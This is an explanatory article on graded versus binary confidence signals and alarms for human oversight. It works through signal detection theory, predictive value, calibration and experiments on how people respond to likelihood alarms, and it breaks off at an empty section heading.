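# Graded AI confidence signals and the quality of human oversight

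## What is a graded confidence signal, and what does an overseer do with it?

A graded confidence signal is an output from an AI system or alarm that uses levels, words, colours or numbers to show how likely the system is to be right. A binary alert has only two states, such as "problem" and "no problem". Both are meant for an overseer, the person who decides whether to accept what the system reports, reject it, or check it against independent evidence first. Checking takes time, so an overseer with many cases has to choose which to check, and a graded signal may help. Engineers and psychologists first studied this problem in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. It now comes up wherever people review AI outputs, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

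In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. They argue that this person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Of these, a confidence signal can add only to the overseer's knowledge. They note that earlier research found inconsistent benefits from adding confidence scores to system outputs.

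In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, for example, Zhou (2026) simulated the work of a subway baggage screener who gets automated advice on each X-ray image. In the binary version, the advice is "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version adds two messages between them: "Warning", for a possible forbidden item, and "Possible safe", for a bag in which the system found nothing but has low confidence in the result. The screener can follow the advice, overrule it, or search the image more carefully before deciding.

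### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

In Zhou's simulation 30% of the bags held a forbidden item. This share of cases with a real problem is the base rate. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the design led to these counts per 100 bags (the last column follows from the other two):

| Version and message | Bags with an item | Bags without | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: Danger | 24 | 14 | 63% |
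| Binary: Safe | 6 | 56 | 10% |
| Graded: Danger | 17 | 5 | 77% |
| Graded: Warning | 7 | 9 | 44% |
| Graded: Possible safe | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Graded: Safe | 2 | 40 | 5% |

The binary rows show the four outcomes of signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions from uncertain evidence. There are 24 hits (an alert and a real item), 6 misses (no alert but a real item), 14 false alarms (an alert but no item) and 56 correct rejections (no alert and no item). The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts at a given level that are true. For the binary "Danger" alert, it is 24 out of 38, or 63%. Grading splits those 38 alerts into two groups, with PPVs of 77% and 44%.

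A separate measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), expresses how well the system tells the two kinds of bag apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is 24 out of 30, or 0.80, and the false alarm rate is 14 out of 70, or 0.20. The function z converts these proportions into positions on the standard bell curve, 0.84 and −0.84, and d′ is the difference between them, 1.68. One can picture the system scoring each bag on the strength of the evidence. Bags with an item score higher on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the system does no better than chance. Much AI research uses AUROC for the same purpose. It is the probability that a random problem case gets a higher score than a random no-problem case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the bell curves are equally wide, a d′ of 1.68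 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88.

A threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system moves from one message to the next. The binary aid has one threshold and Zhou's graded aid has three. Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms but does not change d′. A screener who acts only on the graded "Danger" gets 17 hits and 5 false alarms; one who acts on everything except "Safe" gets 28 hits and 30 false alarms. Both policies again give a d′ of roughly 1.6 or 1.7; the difference comes from rounding to whole bags. A graded signal is therefore equivalent to several binary alarms of equal quality shown in one display. It gives the screener more of the system's evidence about a bag, although the system has no more evidence than before.

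It also matters where the extra levels are added. "Possible safe" marks some of the bags that the binary aid would have passed. Of the 6 items that the binary aid misses, 4 are among the 20 bags with this message, so a screener looking for misses has fewer bags to search than with an aid that grades only its alerts.

### Why most alarms are false when problems are rare

A base rate of 30% suits a laboratory, where participants have to meet enough problems in an hour. Suppose instead that one bag in 1,000 holds a forbidden item, and that the alarm is far better than Zhou's: it catches 99% of the items and goes off for only 1% of the harmless bags, a d′ of about 4.7. Among 100,000 bags, 100 hold an item and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off for 999 of the 99,900 harmless bags. Of 1,098 alerts, 99 are true, a PPV of 9%. The general formula is:

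PPV = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

When a problem is rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so infrequent that most warnings will be false, even from a sensitive detector with a low false alarm rate.

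Designers often accept more false alarms on purpose by setting the threshold low, because a miss can be a disaster and a false alarm is usually a nuisance. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk built a laboratory alarm with a low threshold, a d′ of 1.7 and a base rate of 30%. Per 100 cases, it gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true and 39 false (a PPV of 0.43), and missed about one event.

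The same formula applies to each level of a graded signal. If Zhou's screening aid moved unchanged to a station where 3% of bags held an item, the PPV of "Danger" would fall from 77% to about 20%, and that of "Warning" from 44% to about 5%. The words and colours on the screen would be the same, so an overseer who relied on experience from the first station would greatly overestimate how likely a flagged bag was to hold an item.

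### Calibration and discrimination

When a person reviews an AI system's answers, the problem to detect is usually a wrong answer, so a stated confidence of 80% means a 20% chance of a problem. The quality of this signal depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If the signal is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates cases with a problem from cases without one, which d′ and AUROC measure.

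If a system gets 70 of 100 answers right and attaches "70%" to every answer, its confidence figures are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. A reviewer with time for 50 checks will find 15 of the 30 errors on average, the same as by checking at random. If a second system also gets 70 right but attaches "90%" to half of its answers and "50%" to the other half, and both figures are accurate, then 25 of the 30 errors are in the 50% half. A reviewer who spends all 50 checks there will find all 25. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first system and about 0.74 for the second.

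Discrimination can also exist without calibration. If the more informative system displayed "99%" and "95%" instead of "90%" and "50%", the order of the answers would not change, the AUROC would still be 0.74, and a reviewer who checked the lower-scoring half would still find 25 errors. But a reviewer who checks only answers below 90% would check nothing and let all 30 errors through. An engineer with a record of past answers could repair these labels by replacing them with the true frequencies. The constant "70%" cannot be repaired this way because it does not distinguish one answer from another.

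### Compliance, reliance and how they fail

An overseer responds to the absence of an alert as well as to alerts. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* named acting on an alert "compliance" and refraining from action when there is no alert "reliance," terms that alarm researchers still use. For example, a screener complies by opening a bag when the signal reads "Danger" and relies on the signal by letting a bag through when it reads "Safe."

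Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found that people's reliance depended on how often the alarm's alerts were correct (the PPV), but their compliance did not depend on how often its silence was correct. This only partly supports the view that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with the false-alarm-prone alarm steered worse than those with a perfect alarm, even before any alert had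 sounded, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. They were also the worst at detecting failures, with a d′ of 2.04, against 2.61 with the miss-prone alarm and 3.03 with no alarm. These figures are rough because each group had only about eight people, but false alarms clearly did more harm than just causing a few unnecessary responses.

Research on AI advice uses "reliance" differently, to mean following a recommendation. For example, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on automation when its information is accurate and avoiding it otherwise. Acting on a correct "Danger" is reliance in this sense, but Meyer calls it compliance. In the list below, "reliance" has Meyer's meaning, while "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" have the meanings AI researchers give them.

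| Term | Meaning | Example in baggage screening |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Acting on an alert | Opening a bag on "Danger" |
| Reliance | Refraining from action while there is no alert | Passing a bag on "Safe" |
| Over-reliance | Accepting a wrong AI output | Passing a bag with a knife in it on a wrong "Safe" |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting a correct AI output | Passing a bag with a knife in it despite "Danger" |
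| Automation bias | A tendency to follow automated advice, or trust its silence, in place of one's own checking | Deciding from the message without searching the image |
| Cry-wolf effect | Fewer or slower responses to alerts after many false ones | Skipping a "Danger" because the last ten were wrong |
| Alarm fatigue | Declining attention over time as alerts keep coming and few are true | Failing to notice the message late in a shift |

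Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Romeo and Conti explain that a person makes an error of commission by taking a wrong action on faulty advice without verifying it against other information. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid gave no alert. Grading alerts may help against commission, since a "Warning" prompts the person to check again where a "Danger" might not. It can help against omission only if the aid also grades cases where it would otherwise give no alert, as with "Possible safe".

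Many medical authors use the cry-wolf effect to explain alarm fatigue, but *Alarm fatigue in the ward* (Kristensen, Edworthy and Özcan, 2016) objects that it explains only part of the problem. The cry-wolf effect explains why a nurse who hears and understands an alarm might choose not to respond if it is usually false, but not why a nurse might stop noticing the sound. The paper adds that researchers tend to infer fatigue from missed responses without asking what was going on in the person's mind. A graded signal's information about likelihood can improve the choice of whether to respond, but it doesn't help someone who has stopped noticing the signal.

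### Where the likelihood alarm came from

Automated monitors were spreading through factories, flight decks and power plants in the 1980s. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the monitor and its operator as one detection system with two stages. The machine watches the process and raises alerts, and the operator, whom they called an alerted monitor, contributes to the same decision. On this view, an alarm with a good d′ (a measure of how well it distinguishes signal from noise) can still work poorly in the combined system if its alerts lead the operator to respond badly.

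Three years later, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm display. An automated monitor computes how likely an event is and encodes that likelihood in the alert, so the operator does not have to read a separate instrument. They tested colour and synthetic speech versions on people who were tracking a target while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. They reported that such displays can improve how people divide attention between tasks.

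Graded alerts were proposed to address the many false alarms that a low threshold produces. A designer could keep the low threshold, so that few problems are missed, and add a higher one to mark the alerts that deserve immediate action. The three-level alarm that Wiczorek and colleagues tested splits their 68 alerts into 16 red alarms with a PPV of 0.88 and 52 yellow warnings with a PPV of 0.29. They also describe a hoped-for benefit to trust. A false alarm looks like a mistake by the system, but a yellow light with the message that a value is "potentially too high" means only that there might be a problem, so a harmless case does not prove it wrong and may do less damage to trust.

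The yellow level contains about 15 of the 29 true alerts, slightly more than the red level. An operator who ignored yellow alerts would miss over half of the real problems. Whether a graded signal helps therefore depends on how operators respond to middle-level alerts, and above all on whether they can check them.

### Likelihood, urgency and severity

Yellow and red can stand for likelihood, urgency or severity. A car's collision warning may show urgency by turning from yellow to red as the time left to brake runs out, while a hospital monitor may reserve red for the most severe conditions, those that can kill. These measures can rank items in the same bag differently. Zhou's forbidden items ranged from scissors to guns, and a faint outline that might be a gun is less likely to be a forbidden item than a clear pair of scissors, but would be far more serious if it were one.

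Likelihood, urgency and severity also call for different responses. Low likelihood is a reason to check before acting, low urgency is a reason to finish something else first, and high severity is a reason to check even when the likelihood is small. An overseer who sees a yellow light without knowing which of these it stands for cannot tell whether to look closer or wait. Alarm sounds raise the same problem. Kristensen and colleagues report that users often find new alarm sounds too urgent or not urgent enough for the situation, and argue that an alarm should sound as urgent as the situation is. When a monitor detects a possible cardiac arrest, the cause may well be a loose electrode, but someone still has to go to the bedside at once. If the monitor gives a soft yellow alert to reflect the low likelihood, staff could leave it for later.

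## How much could an ideal overseer gain from extra confidence levels?

An ideal overseer knows how often the AI is right at each confidence level and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. No real person works this way, but calculating how much this overseer gains from extra levels gives an upper limit on what those levels can contribute.

The alarm that Wiczorek and colleagues built makes a convenient example, because they tested a four-level version alongside the two- and three-level ones. Their participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where the alarm assessed containers of the finished product and the participants decided which containers to repair. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The four-level alarm sorted them as follows (the counts are rounded):

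| Level | Containers | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 18% |
| Green | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3% |

The simpler alarms merge some of these levels. The three-level alarm combines amber and yellow into its 52 warnings, and the binary alarm adds red to make its 68 alerts. A designer could also build a second binary alarm with a higher threshold, between yellow and amber. It would give 34 alerts, 23 of them true, and stay silent for the other 66 containers, 7 of which are faulty. All four alarms have a d′ of about 1.7, so they differ only in the number and position of their thresholds.

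### When the overseer can only accept or reject

Participants in the experiment had no evidence except the alarm. They lost two points whenever they repaired a sound container or passed a faulty one. When the penalties for the two errors are equal, an ideal overseer repairs a container if the chance of a fault is above 50% and passes it otherwise.

With the low-threshold binary alarm, the chance of a fault is only 43% even after an alert. The ideal overseer therefore ignores the alarm, passes everything and makes 30 errors, as many as with no alarm at all. Obeying the alarm would be worse, with 39 needless repairs and 1 missed fault.

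The three-level alarm cuts the errors to 18. The overseer repairs the red containers, 2 of which are sound, and passes the rest, missing 15 faults among the warnings and 1 among the green containers. Adding a fourth level doesn't reduce the errors, because an amber container is as likely to be sound as faulty, so the overseer makes 9 errors whether they repair the amber containers or pass them. The total is 2 + 9 + 6 + 1, again 18. The binary alarm with the moved threshold also gives 18 without the extra levels, from 11 needless repairs and 7 missed faults.

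So in this case grading only makes up for a badly placed threshold. If the overseer saw an exact probability for every container, the errors would fall to about 17, but a binary alarm with its threshold at 50% would do equally well. Wiczorek and colleagues similarly suspected that the advantage of their four-level alarm might have come from its middle threshold rather than the number of levels.

### What extra levels can add in general

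A result from the economics of information explains why two levels are enough here. A designer who knows how the overseer weighs the possible outcomes could replace a detailed signal with the action the overseer would take on seeing it. The overseer would follow the display and end up no worse off. *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (2018) uses this argument to reduce any signal to two levels when the only choices are to accept or reject. *Persuading a Credible Agent* (2024) generalizes it, showing that a signal needs no more levels than there are actions. An overseer who can accept, reject or check would need at most three.

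Extra levels can't hurt an ideal overseer either. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) calls one source of information a coarsening of another if it is never more informative, whatever the true state of the world. A three-level alarm that merges amber and yellow is a coarsening of the four-level alarm. An overseer with four levels can always treat amber and yellow alike, so every policy that works with three levels is still available.

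Adding noise to a signal, which theorists call garbling, cannot raise the expected utility of a decision, according to *Multi-agent decision making* (2026). David Blackwell proved the full theorem in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it holds for every prior belief and every way of weighting errors, provided that the decision-maker updates beliefs correctly. Real overseers may misread extra confidence levels or waste time on them, and the theorem does not rule out losses from either.

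For an ideal overseer, extra confidence levels either help or make no difference. They improve on a binary alarm with the best threshold if the overseer can check cases before deciding, has some evidence of their own, or weighs misses against false alarms in a way that the designer doesn't know or that differs from other users.

### When the overseer can check

Suppose that the overseer can open a container and test it, which always reveals the truth. Let p be the chance of a fault, let an error cost 1 and let a check cost k. The expected cost of each action is then:

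- passing the container: p
- repairing it: 1 − p
- checking it first: k

Without a check, the overseer should take whichever of the first two actions has the lower expected cost, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A check is worthwhile when that cost exceeds k, the cost of the check. If k is 0.2, the overseer should check every container whose chance of a fault is between 20% and 80%, repair those above 80% and pass those below 20%.

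The same rule applies in machine learning to a classifier that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) credits the rule to Chow (1970) and points out that with a penalty of 0.2, someone who knows that a probability is above 0.8 gains nothing from learning whether it is also above 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision stays the same. Extra levels are useful only if they separate cases that call for different actions.

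Applied to the 100 containers, the rule gives these results:

| Alarm | Checks | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Binary, low threshold | 68 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Binary, moved threshold | 34 | 7 | 13.8 |
| Three levels | 52 | 3 | 13.4 |
| Four levels | 18 | 9 | 12.6 |

With four levels, for example, the overseer repairs all the red containers (2 errors), checks the 18 amber ones at a cost of 3.6, and passes the yellow and green ones (7 errors).

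The low-threshold binary alarm, useless when the overseer could not check, now saves more than a quarter of the cost of checking everything, because it clears 32 containers and sends only the other 68 for inspection. The number of checks falls to 52 with three levels and 18 with four. The total cost falls much less, from 14.6 with the binary alarm to 12.6 with four levels, because the overseer with four levels leaves 9 errors instead of 1. Six of these errors are in the yellow group, where the 34 checks needed to prevent them would cost 6.8, slightly more than the 6 that the errors cost. If each check cost 0.17 instead of 0.2, the overseer should check the yellow containers too, and four levels would no longer require fewer checks than three.

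Threshold placement still matters. A binary alarm with its threshold at 20% would cost about 13.1, slightly less than the three-level alarm that Wiczorek and colleagues used. A three-level alarm with thresholds at 20% and 80% would cost about 12.0, less than their four-level alarm, and giving an exact percentage for each container could not lower the cost further. With the best thresholds for each design, a three-level alarm therefore costs about 8% less than a binary one.

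The gain from extra levels also depends on how much loss each check adds. At 0.05, the overseer checks every alert, whatever its colour, and the low-threshold binary, three-level and four-level alarms all give a total loss of 4.4. At 0.4, the four-level alarm gives a loss of 16.2, compared with 18 for both the three-level alarm and the moved binary alarm. At 0.5 or more, checking is never worthwhile, so the overseer only accepts or rejects. Grading helps most between these extremes, when it is worth checking doubtful cases but not every alert.

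At a price of 0.3, the binary alarm with the moved threshold costs 17.2, less than the three-level alarm's 18. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because neither alarm is a coarsening of the other. The moved threshold separates amber from yellow, which the three-level alarm does not. The theorem supports adding a threshold to an existing alarm, but it doesn't show that every three-level alarm is better than every binary one.

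The range of probabilities worth checking also depends on the cost of each error and the accuracy of the check. If a missed fault costs M and a needless repair costs F, a check is worthwhile when p × M and (1 − p) × F both exceed its price. With M = 8, F = 1 and a price of 0.2, the range runs from 2.5% to 80%, so even the green containers, with a 3% chance of a fault, are worth checking. If both errors cost 1 but the check is wrong 10% of the time, an overseer who follows its result should add 0.1 to its price. At a price of 0.2, this narrows the range from 20–80% to 30–70%, so the three-level alarm's warnings, at 29%, are no longer worth checking.

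### When the overseer has evidence of their own

Many overseers have some evidence of their own, as a baggage screener has the X-ray image. Suppose the chemical plant's overseer can look at a container but can't test it, and that looking gives a d′ of 1. By looking alone, an ideal overseer makes about 25 errors per 100 containers.

Robinson and Sorkin described in 1985 how such a person should use a binary alarm. In their contingent criterion model, which Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call the usual account of binary aids, the overseer sets a new threshold for their own evidence after each signal. An alert lowers the threshold, so weaker visual evidence is enough to justify a repair. Silence raises it. When the two errors cost the same, the best threshold is:

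threshold = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′human

Here p is the chance of a fault given the signal, and ln is the natural logarithm. The scale is in standard deviations, with zero midway between the average sound container (−0.5) and the average faulty one (+0.5). After a red signal the threshold is −1.9, so the overseer repairs the container unless it looks exceptionally good. After amber it is 0, so the overseer goes by appearance alone. After yellow it is 1.5. After green it is 3.4, so almost no container looks bad enough to justify a repair.

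The low-threshold binary alarm allows the ideal overseer only two settings, 0.3 after an alert and 3.4 after silence, and the overseer makes about 21 errors with it. Errors fall to 16 with either the moved binary alarm or the three-level alarm, and to 14 with the four-level alarm. These three alarms were tied at 18 when the overseer had no other evidence. The fourth level now helps because it identifies the containers for which the alarm is least informative, and the overseer's own look can decide those cases.

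An aid could go further and pass on the strength of its evidence directly. The best response is then to take a weighted average of the aid's evidence and one's own, with weights in proportion to the two d′ values. Bartlett and McCarley call this the optimal weighting model. If the errors of the human and the aid are independent, the team's sensitivity is:

d′team = √(d′human² + d′aid²)

The formula follows from weighting each source by its d′. The average weighted sums for faulty and sound containers then differ by d′human² + d′aid², and the standard deviation of the weighted sum is the square root of that quantity. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the team's d′, √(d′human² + d′aid²). For a human d′ of 1 and an aid d′ of 1.7, the team's d′ is 1.97, which again means about 14 errors per 100 containers. Within rounding, four levels already capture all of the benefit.

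The weights matter when the two sources differ in quality. Equal weights give a team d′ of (d′human + d′aid) ÷ √2. In the container example this is 1.91, only slightly below the result with optimal weights. But if an aid with a d′ of 3 assists a person with a d′ of 1, equal weighting gives 2.83, less than the aid achieves alone, while optimal weighting gives 3.16.

To find out how much a binary aid loses by comparison, Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best team d′ for many combinations of human and aid. For each one they let the human respond ideally and moved the aid's threshold until the team did as well as possible. A simple formula fits their results closely:

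d′team ≈ √(d′human² + d′aid² − 0.3 × d′human × d′aid)

The subtracted term is the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to two levels. The binary figures in the table below come from Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, and the last column follows from optimal weighting.

| Human d′ | Aid d′ | Best team d′ with a binary aid | Best team d′ with the aid's full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
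| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.24 |

Full evidence raises the team's d′ by 4% to 9%, and by their formula the proportional gain is largest when human and aid are equally good. Any graded signal can therefore improve at most modestly on a well-placed binary one. The last row is more favourable to grading when measured by what the human adds. A person with a d′ of 1 raises the better aid's performance by only 0.06 when the aid is binary, but by 0.24 when the person knows how strong the aid's evidence is in each case. Without that knowledge, the person has little basis for deciding when to overrule a system that is usually more accurate.

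Both columns assume that, for a given kind of case, the human and the aid make independent errors. Meyer and Kuchar warn that people and aids often receive correlated information, which lowers the possible benefit. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best team d′ becomes:

d′team = √[(d′human² + d′aid² − 2r × d′human × d′aid) ÷ (1 − r²)]

If the overseer has a d′ of 1, the aid has a d′ of 1.7 and the correlation is 0.5, their combined d′ is 1.71, practically the same as the aid's alone. An overseer who looks at the same blurred image as the system and finds the same cases hard may have almost nothing to add, however finely the system grades its confidence. An overseer with a different source of evidence, such as a patient's history or a second sensor, has much more to gain.

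### When overseers have different costs

So far the designer has known how much loss each error causes. Suppose instead that two plants with different losses use the same alarm, again with no checks and no other evidence. In one, a missed fault and a needless repair each cause a loss of 1. In the other, a needless repair still causes a loss of 1, but a missed fault causes a loss of 8 because the product is dangerous. The overseer at the second plant should repair any container with more than a one-in-nine chance of a fault, which includes the yellow ones.

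The low-threshold binary alarm suits the dangerous plant, where the weighted error total is 47, but produces 30 errors at the ordinary plant. Moving the threshold reduces the ordinary plant's total to 18 but raises the dangerous plant's to 67. The four-level alarm achieves the lower total at both plants, 18 and 47, because each overseer can choose which colours to act on. The low threshold, which looked badly placed earlier, is therefore wrong only for an overseer who gives both kinds of error equal weight.

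Weather forecasters have long dealt with this problem, since one forecast has to serve many users. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it with a model in which protection costs C and an unprotected user loses L if the bad weather comes. A user should protect whenever the probability exceeds C ÷ L. This ratio varies widely between users. Richardson quotes estimates of 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, so a 10% chance of frost is high enough for fruit growers to protect their trees but too low for road crews to grit.

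Richardson, who worked at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, tested this on forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single yes-or-no forecast had no value for users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions, helped a much wider range of users. Some of that advantage may come from the ensemble's extra information rather than from grading. But converting the ensemble's probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with one fixed threshold also reduced the range of users who benefited.

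For this purpose, the displayed probabilities must be accurate across the whole range where users might set their thresholds. *U-Calibration* (2023) studies forecasts for users whose losses the forecaster doesn't know, and proves that tuning forecasts to a single accuracy measure, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome), cannot guarantee good decisions for all of them. Well-calibrated forecasts do guarantee that, over a long run, no user does much worse per decision than with the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.

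## Do people respond better to graded alerts than to binary ones?

An ideal overseer acts on either all alerts at a given level or none of them, but few people do this. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the participants answered alarms at a rate close to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered nearly every alarm or nearly none.

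Matching lowers accuracy when people have no information beyond the alarm itself. Suppose that 75 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who answers them all is right 75 times. Someone who matches answers 75 of them without knowing which are true. On average, that person answers about 56 true alarms and ignores about 6 false ones, and so is right only about 62 times. In general, if p is the PPV, matching gives a share of right decisions of p² + (1 − p)². Always answering or never answering, whichever is better, gives the larger of p and 1 − p. The loss from matching is greatest at a PPV of 25% or 75% and small near 0% or 100%. There is no loss at 50%, because every response rate is then right half the time.

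A wider range of PPVs shows when people match and when they don't. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), 56 students worked in the simulated chemical plant with a binary alarm. Its PPV was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, saw a table of the alarm's true record, and then judged another 200 containers while doing an arithmetic task that also earned points. In the last 100 trials, 16 of the 21 students with a PPV of 70% or 90% answered at least nine alarms in ten. Of the 35 with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all of them, although at least half were false.

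The average response rates in the low-PPV groups closely resembled matching, but individuals used quite different strategies. Students who responded to some alarms and ignored others tended to respond more often than matching would predict, at a rate of 66% when half the alarms were true and 20% when a tenth were. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm, and compromised.

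Every student trusted a green light as long as it was right about 86% of the time or more. When it was less accurate, some students began to repair containers that the alarm had passed. In the group where a green light was right just 41% of the time, two students repaired nearly all of these containers.

A likelihood alarm might help people with these habits more than it helps an ideal overseer. When alerts have a middling PPV, people waver and disagree about whether to respond. A likelihood alarm splits those alerts into a group that nearly everyone will answer and a group that people can safely ignore most of the time.

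### The first experiments

In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues tested their original likelihood alarm on only four people. The display's four levels graded the absence of a signal as well as the alerts, dividing "no signal" into a more certain and a less certain state. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that the added levels had no effect on tracking but improved judgments of the monitored numbers when the tracking was difficult. A result from four participants justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

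In a larger study, *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005), 30 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while an alarm on a second screen, at a right angle to the first, warned of engine trouble. Each student did one half-hour session with a binary alarm and one with a likelihood alarm. Both alarms gave 100 alerts per session, 18 true and 82 false. The likelihood alarm marked 16 of them as "DANGER", of which 14 were true (88%), and the other 84 as "WARNING", of which 4 were true (5%). To answer an alert, a student turned from the flying task and opened a screen showing the engines' oil temperature and pressure, then decided whether to reset the system.

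With the binary alarm, the students answered 56% of the true alerts and 54% of the false ones. The rates were nearly equal, as expected when true and false alerts look and sound identical. With the likelihood alarm, they answered 80% of the true alerts and 27% of the false ones, and fewer alerts overall (37% against 54%). The increase in responses to true alerts was larger when the flying was harder. These rates imply that the students answered about 96% of the "DANGER" alerts and 25% of the "WARNING" alerts. The 25% is again higher than matching would predict, since only one warning in twenty was true.

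The scoring rules allow a comparison with an ideal user. Students lost three points for ignoring a true alert and earned three for finding and fixing a real problem. They earned one point for ignoring a false alert, and their score didn't change if they opened the screen for a false alert and then cancelled correctly. Opening the screen therefore gave a higher expected score than ignoring the alert whenever the alert had more than a one-in-seven chance of being true. An ideal user would have opened the screen for all 100 binary alerts, scoring 54, and for only the 16 "DANGER" alerts of the likelihood alarm, scoring 110. If the students always judged the engine readings correctly, their response rates correspond to about 44 points with the binary alarm and 92 with the likelihood alarm. They got over 80% of the possible score both times, so most of the improvement came from the higher score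 the extra level made possible. These figures leave out any harm to the students' flying.

In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload*, a master's thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, Bustamante (2005) reports that students also did better at resetting the engines with the likelihood alarm. However, "DANGER" appeared in red with a high-pitched tone, and "WARNING" in yellow with a low one. Although the students knew how likely each kind of alert was to be true, they may have answered the red alerts partly because those seemed more urgent. Bustamante and Bliss argue from earlier research that the PPV outweighs any such effect.

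Grading should matter less when nearly every alert is true. Clark and Bustamante (2008) confirmed this in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, using 40 students and a similar flying task. They varied the type of alarm and the probability of an engine malfunction, which was either 10% or 90%. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0.5 means that a person answers true and false alarms equally often. At 10%, the score was 0.51 with the binary alarm and 0.77 with the likelihood alarm. At 90%, it was 0.50 with both, because the students answered practically every alarm whatever its level. That was a sensible response, and even an ideal user would have gained little from the levels at 90%.

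Both of these studies are weaker evidence for grading than they look. A binary alarm gives its users no way to tell true alerts from false ones, so they were bound to score near 0.5, and anyone who paid even slight attention to the graded alarm's levels would score higher. The binary alarms also had a low threshold, and neither study tested one with the higher threshold, which would have sounded only for the "DANGER" cases.

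### A cockpit experiment with no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, and found that three-level alerts had no general advantage over binary ones. The pilots kept a cursor inside a target with one hand while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles of their own. The binary alert was either a red border around the display or a voice announcing a conflict. The three-level version added an amber border, or a milder spoken message, for aircraft that would pass either three miles away, which counted as a conflict, or four miles away, which did not.

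In the first experiment, the extra level made no overall difference to the pilots' speed or accuracy in detecting conflicts, and their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. In the second, where the alert had a lower threshold, three levels made the pilots less accurate when the tracking was difficult, and also slower if the alert was visual. Colcombe's (2006) dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*, reported four experiments on the same kind of display and likewise found that likelihood alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

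The middle level, amber, was only partly a signal of confidence. It meant that an aircraft would pass close to the three-mile limit, so a pilot could reasonably have read it as showing how near the danger was rather than how sure the system was. But about half of the amber aircraft were real conflicts, so the colour was also informative about likelihood.

A more serious problem is that the graded system's red alerts were hardly more reliable than the binary alerts. In the first experiment, the binary alert had a positive predictive value of 78%, and the red alert had one of 81%. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The amber level covered uncertain cases from both sides of the old threshold, which the pilots, who could see the traffic for themselves, would also have found hardest to judge. The binary alert was also already correct often enough for most people to respond to it. Likelihood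 alarms are meant for systems whose alerts are mostly false, and we can learn little about those systems from these experiments. The experiments do show that an extra level can take more attention and time, which the theory of the ideal user leaves out.

### Two, three and four levels compared

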